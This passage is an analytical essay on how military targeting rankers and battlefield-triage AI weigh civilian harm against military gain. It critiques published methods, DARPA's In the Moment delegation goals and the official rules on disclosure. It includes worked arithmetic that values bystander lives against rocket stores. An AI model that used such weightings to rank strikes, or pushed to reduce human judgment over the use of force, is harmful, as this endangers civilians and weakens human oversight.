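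Multi-criteria methods combine several scores into one by giving each a stated weight. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that a person usually either sets the weights before the software generates options or chooses among the best options afterward. Neither approach works well in a simulation of thousands of situations, because nobody has time to judge each one. They therefore have the software calculate the weights, while the commander approves the measures beforehand and picks from a short list of plans at the end.

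Their worked example uses synthetic data to compare two kinds of scenario for an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 averages 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, where a higher figure means that a strike is easier to justify. Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. Three formulas for the weights gave two different answers:

| How the software set the weights | Weight on proportionality | Scenario ranked first |
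|---|---|---|
| From how each measure's variance divides between the scenarios | 0.46 | 1 |
| From a comparison of the two measures | 0.50 | 1 |
| From the gap between the simulation and an expert's figures | 0.93 | 2 |

Scenario 1 ranks first whenever the weight on proportionality is below about 0.54, so the choice of formula determined the result. Akay and colleagues conclude that the weights need to reflect human judgment.

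However, even the third formula, the only one with direct human input, does not use the expert's view of how much proportionality matters relative to protecting troops. The expert supplies figures for how each measure divides between the scenarios, and the formula gives a measure more weight the further those figures are from the simulation's. If the expert's figures for proportionality had matched the simulation's exactly, proportionality would have had zero weight and scenario 1 would have come first. When there are only two measures, the second formula gives each a weight of 0.50 regardless of the data.

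The reasoning behind the method is also doubtful when lives are at stake. Akay and colleagues argue that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. But if casualties are exactly equal, they can't affect the ranking at any weight. Reducing their weight changes the ranking only when casualties differ, which is when they ought to count. High casualties in every scenario may also be a reason to reject every option.

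Akay and colleagues assume that the commander has already built the importance of each attribute into the scale used to measure it. The value judgment therefore stays in the scale, where people can miss it as easily as in the brigade's rescaled table. Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous system could use the method to decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's figures.

### A dial for the commander's risk tolerance

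*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes that the commander turn a dial to show how much risk is acceptable. For each target, software would combine that setting with the AI's confidence to determine how many steps people must check. At the maximum level of oversight, a person verifies every step. At the minimum, AI detects the target, chooses the weapon and estimates the risk of unintended harm, and an officer reviews the result before authorizing the attack.

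The software uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. For example, a risk setting of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and an AI confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each at a quarter of full strength, and the software averages their results to set the level of oversight.

This design makes one tradeoff explicit, between speed and verification. The commander decides how to balance them before seeing the individual targets. In the first hours of the war with Iran, by contrast, commanders reportedly settled the same tradeoff by bypassing alerts.

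But a setting of 33 has no definite meaning. Lowrance and colleagues considered letting commanders set the confidence threshold but decided that this would not be intuitive. They could instead ask how many wrong targets a commander would accept to find nine real ones, which is easy to understand and translates directly into a threshold. A single dial also combines different risks. A commander may be willing to accept more danger to soldiers but not to residents. Lowrance and colleagues also expect the setting to stay the same for some time, so a choice made for open country could still apply when the fighting reaches a town.

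They have not tested the design. They suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require by tracking how often people had to correct its past decisions. Steps that nobody checks would never be corrected, so the software might come to treat them as reliable, much as a retrained ranker could treat unchecked farmhouses as empty.

### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to build algorithms that copy the priorities of particular people. It announced the program, In the Moment, as a way to match algorithms with "trusted human decision-makers" where experts do not agree on a right answer (DARPA, 2022). The program first addressed battlefield triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first. DARPA assigned separate teams to measure people's attributes, build the algorithms and evaluate them, with ethical and legal experts advising throughout (DARPA,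 2023).

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested an early method on 62 written scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote the possible answers to reflect high or low levels of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favor patients who seem more deserving. The researchers described an attribute to a language model, told it to decide like someone high or low in that attribute, and combined several of its answers.

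The best model, a version of Llama 2, chose the matching answer 83 percent of the time for high levels and 86 percent for low ones, compared with about 50 percent without these steps. Another model, Falcon, stayed below 50 percent. All the models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test shows only that a model can follow a description of a value. The scenario writers labeled the answers, and the test did not use medics' own choices as the standard.

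Later work used real people. Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that a language model now scores each option on the attributes and a separate statistical step produces the recommendation. This should make the tradeoff easier to inspect, because an auditor can examine the scores and the choice rule separately.

The latest detailed results come from undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes in military medical staff, most of them combat medics:

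| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects priority |
| Affiliation focus | How much a patient's connection to the medic's own unit affects priority |
| Personal safety | How far medics put their own safety first |
| Search or stay | Whether medics look for more patients or keep treating current ones |

The medics then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their own attributes to different degrees. When 64 of them had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Their trust ratings also rose with the closeness of the match, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Both options were AI systems, so the 85 percent figure does not measure how often medics would rather delegate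 a decision than make it themselves.

The British government's defense laboratory, Dstl, ran a related trial in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how medics in virtual reality reviewed a lead medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, adjusted either to match their attributes or to conflict with them. Dstl had not published results when it announced the trial in March 2026.

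None of these trials settles whose attributes a system should copy. DARPA's *In the Moment* says the algorithms may follow groups or individuals, but the patients, whose lives depend on the order of treatment, do not choose whom the algorithms follow. The researchers also have not agreed on what to measure. The British trial kept merit and affiliation but replaced the other two attributes used in the American work with the patient's likely quality and length of life.

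Some attributes may also be wrong for any system to copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. Favoring a patient from one's own unit is hard to reconcile with that rule, even to break a tie between similar injuries.

This is more worrying because the program measures success by how much people delegate to AI. Kitware writes that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 percent of decisions, up from 60 percent in the first phase. The second phase, which began in April 2025 and covers cybersecurity, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. People may trust a system because it makes the same mistakes they do. A targeting officer who cared little about civilians would probably trust a ranker that gave civilian lives little weight, and if rankers were adjusted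 to individual officers, the weight on a bystander's life would depend on which officer was on duty.

### Recovering weights from past rankings

If nobody stated the weights in advance, an auditor can sometimes estimate them later. A program may put one household ahead of another because that household would benefit more, or because the program gives its benefit more weight. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) presents a method for separating these two reasons.

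The first step is to estimate how much each household would gain, using an experiment in which some people received the benefit and others did not. The second is to search for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. In simplified form, the value of helping a household is

μ × (gain in consumption + λ₁ × gain in schooling + λ₂ × gain in health + C).

Here μ is the weight on that kind of household, λ₁ and λ₂ are the values of schooling and health relative to consumption, and C is the value of including a household regardless of the effect. An error term allows for mistakes and unmeasured factors.

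They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start first, making the rollout an experiment. The program's poverty score ranked indigenous households higher than similar non-indigenous ones. But they also gained so much more from the money that the ranking was consistent with valuing them 11.7 percent less, even though the ranking alone would suggest that the program favored them.

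The weights on outcomes were much less certain. The best estimate put a negative value on preventing a child's sick day, though the margin of error was wide. Björkegren and colleagues also warn that the method assumes a value of zero for any outcome the analyst leaves out. Its weights may differ from what officials wanted if they misjudged who would benefit.

The first step would be difficult in a military audit, because no army could choose its strikes at random. Auditors could use the staff's own estimates instead. Before choosing, the staff would have to record the chance that each candidate was a real target, the military gain from destroying it and the expected civilian deaths, including for candidates they then passed over.

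Two choices show how the second step might work. Suppose that the gain from hitting a rocket store equals the loss from hitting an ordinary building. The brigade ranks a site with a 90 percent chance of being a rocket store and six expected bystander deaths above one with an 80 percent chance and one expected death. By the arithmetic used earlier for the notional queue, this implies that a bystander's life counts for less than 0.04 of a rocket store. The brigade also ranks a site with a 70 percent chance and no expected deaths above one with an 85 percent chance and ten expected deaths, which implies that a life counts for more than 0.03 of a rocket store. Together, the choices imply that the brigade acts as if a rocket store were worth between 25 and 33 lives.

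Real choices would contradict one another, so the auditor would need many records and a statistical method that allows for error. The records would also need enough variety. If the most likely targets always had the most residents, the auditor couldn't separate the weight given to a target's likelihood from the weight given to harming residents. The auditor would also have to know which sites the lawyers had ruled out and which were beyond the aircraft's range, because otherwise those omissions would look like preferences.

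Repeating the calculation with corrected casualty counts would be especially useful. If the weight on civilians looks reasonable with the staff's estimates but very low with the corrected ones, the main problem was the data. If it is very low with both, the staff knowingly accepted the deaths or used a ranker that ignored them.

### Filters and several lists at once

Hard limits sometimes make a weight unnecessary. For example, Lowrance and colleagues write that the US Army's artillery software can already check whether a planned attack violates measures that protect friendly forces, populations, critical infrastructure and religious sites. Leaders usually check again with other staff, probably because they doubt that the system has the latest information.

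A filter suits fixed prohibitions such as a no-strike list, and the brigade could also use one for old information. If it sent any site unobserved for more than 12 hours back for surveillance, sites A and F would leave the queue until someone looked at them again. Filters are less suited to proportionality, where the acceptable harm depends on the military advantage, and they don't rank the remaining sites.

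For those sites, the staff could show the commander several lists under different weights. Björkegren and colleagues did something similar for PROGRESA by calculating what other priorities would have achieved for the same number of families. The table gives the changes from the actual policy:

| Priority | Consumption | School days missed | Children's sick days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every household | +2.3% | −2.4% | +2.8% |
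| Only schooling counts | −0.3% | −17% | +1.6% |
| Only health counts | −0.9% | +1.8% | −11% |

An official can choose among these results without knowing what λ means. The research tool *ALIGN* (2025) has a similar display for triage, which shows how differently adjusted AI decision-makers answer the same case.

The same approach works for the brigade's original six sites. The table is again based on the assumptions that the gain from hitting a rocket store equals the loss from hitting an ordinary building, and that a strike kills everyone in range. It leaves out sites where a strike would do more harm than good on average.

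| Cost of a bystander's death, as a share of the gain from one rocket store | Order of sites |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 0.02 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 0.05 | B, D, C, E, A |
| 0.10 | B, D, E, C |

With two aircraft, the brigade would strike site B under every weight, so the commander only has to decide on the second strike. The second choice is site A at a weight of 0.02 and site D at 0.05 and 0.10. The commander can make that decision without settling on an exact weight for a life.

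A commander who already wanted to strike site A could abuse this freedom by picking whichever weight justified it. Setting a range of weights before anyone sees the day's sites, and recording any later change, would make that harder. The law also restricts the choice, because the commander must pick the least dangerous of several equally valuable targets whatever the table shows.

### Whether a number can express proportionality

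The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock objects to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide in the particular circumstances, and it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. A model instead estimates how closely a case resembles its training data. Woodcock argues that more data would not solve this, because someone still has to decide which facts matter. For example, the expected harm depends on whether people near the target are taking a direct part in the fighting. The judgment also has a moral side that a model cannot supply.

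Her argument about recommendations also applies to explicit weights. A commander who sees 0.05 in an approved table may treat it as the legal value of a life and stop thinking about the case. Jessica Dorsey makes a similar objection to casualty cut-off values, and Dorsey and Bo warn that decision-support systems could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

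Leaving the weight unstated doesn't solve this problem, because a ranked list still applies a weight before any legal judgment begins. Abandoning the score would not help much either. The staff must consider the targets in some order, and a random one would ignore both the rockets and the residents.

Woodcock's objection is therefore a strong reason not to let software declare a strike proportionate, but only a weak reason to hide the weights that determine what people look at first. An army could rank the files with explicit weights and still require a commander to judge each strike without a proportionality score. The screen should then show expected deaths separately, so that the commander judges those rather than the total score. The ranking could still influence the commander, since a site near the top may seem to have passed a test. Woodcock raises a related concern that even software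 which only supplies information can shape legal reasoning through its errors and biases.

### What official texts require

In unusually specific advice from the US National Security Commission on AI in 2021, Horvitz and colleagues recommended documenting thresholds and weights, justifying what a system optimizes, having experts review the tradeoffs repeatedly, and allowing goals to change with the context. They acknowledged that some person or organization has to "make a call about the trade". But this was only advice, and they noted that American national security agencies then had no general standards for building systems consistent with their AI principles.

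The Pentagon's principles, adopted in 2020, call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A developer could satisfy that wording with a document that no targeting officer reads. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes the department's later guidance as lengthy and suggests that commanders start more simply, by asking what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how the operator understands its output. A careful commander might discover the objective this way, but none of the questions is directly about what the score leaves out.

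Binding rules have mostly not required disclosure of the tradeoff. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not cover a ranker that only advises. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a disclosure rule, since it calls for technical documentation of what high-risk civilian systems are designed to optimize and how much their parameters matter. That documentation is for regulators rather than the people who use the scores, and the act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

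No public rule in force in 2026 seems to require an army to tell users of a targeting ranker what the ranker sorts by. Classified contracts or testing plans may require this. The laws of war may also require it indirectly, because staff can hardly choose the least harmful of several equal targets if they wrongly believe the list already accounts for civilians.

Horvitz and colleagues want such documentation made public as far as feasible. For targeting, an army has a good reason to refuse, since an enemy who knew what raised a building's score could manipulate the score. The army could still add one line on the screen to inform the officer who opens the files and the lawyer who reviews the strike that the list does not count residents.
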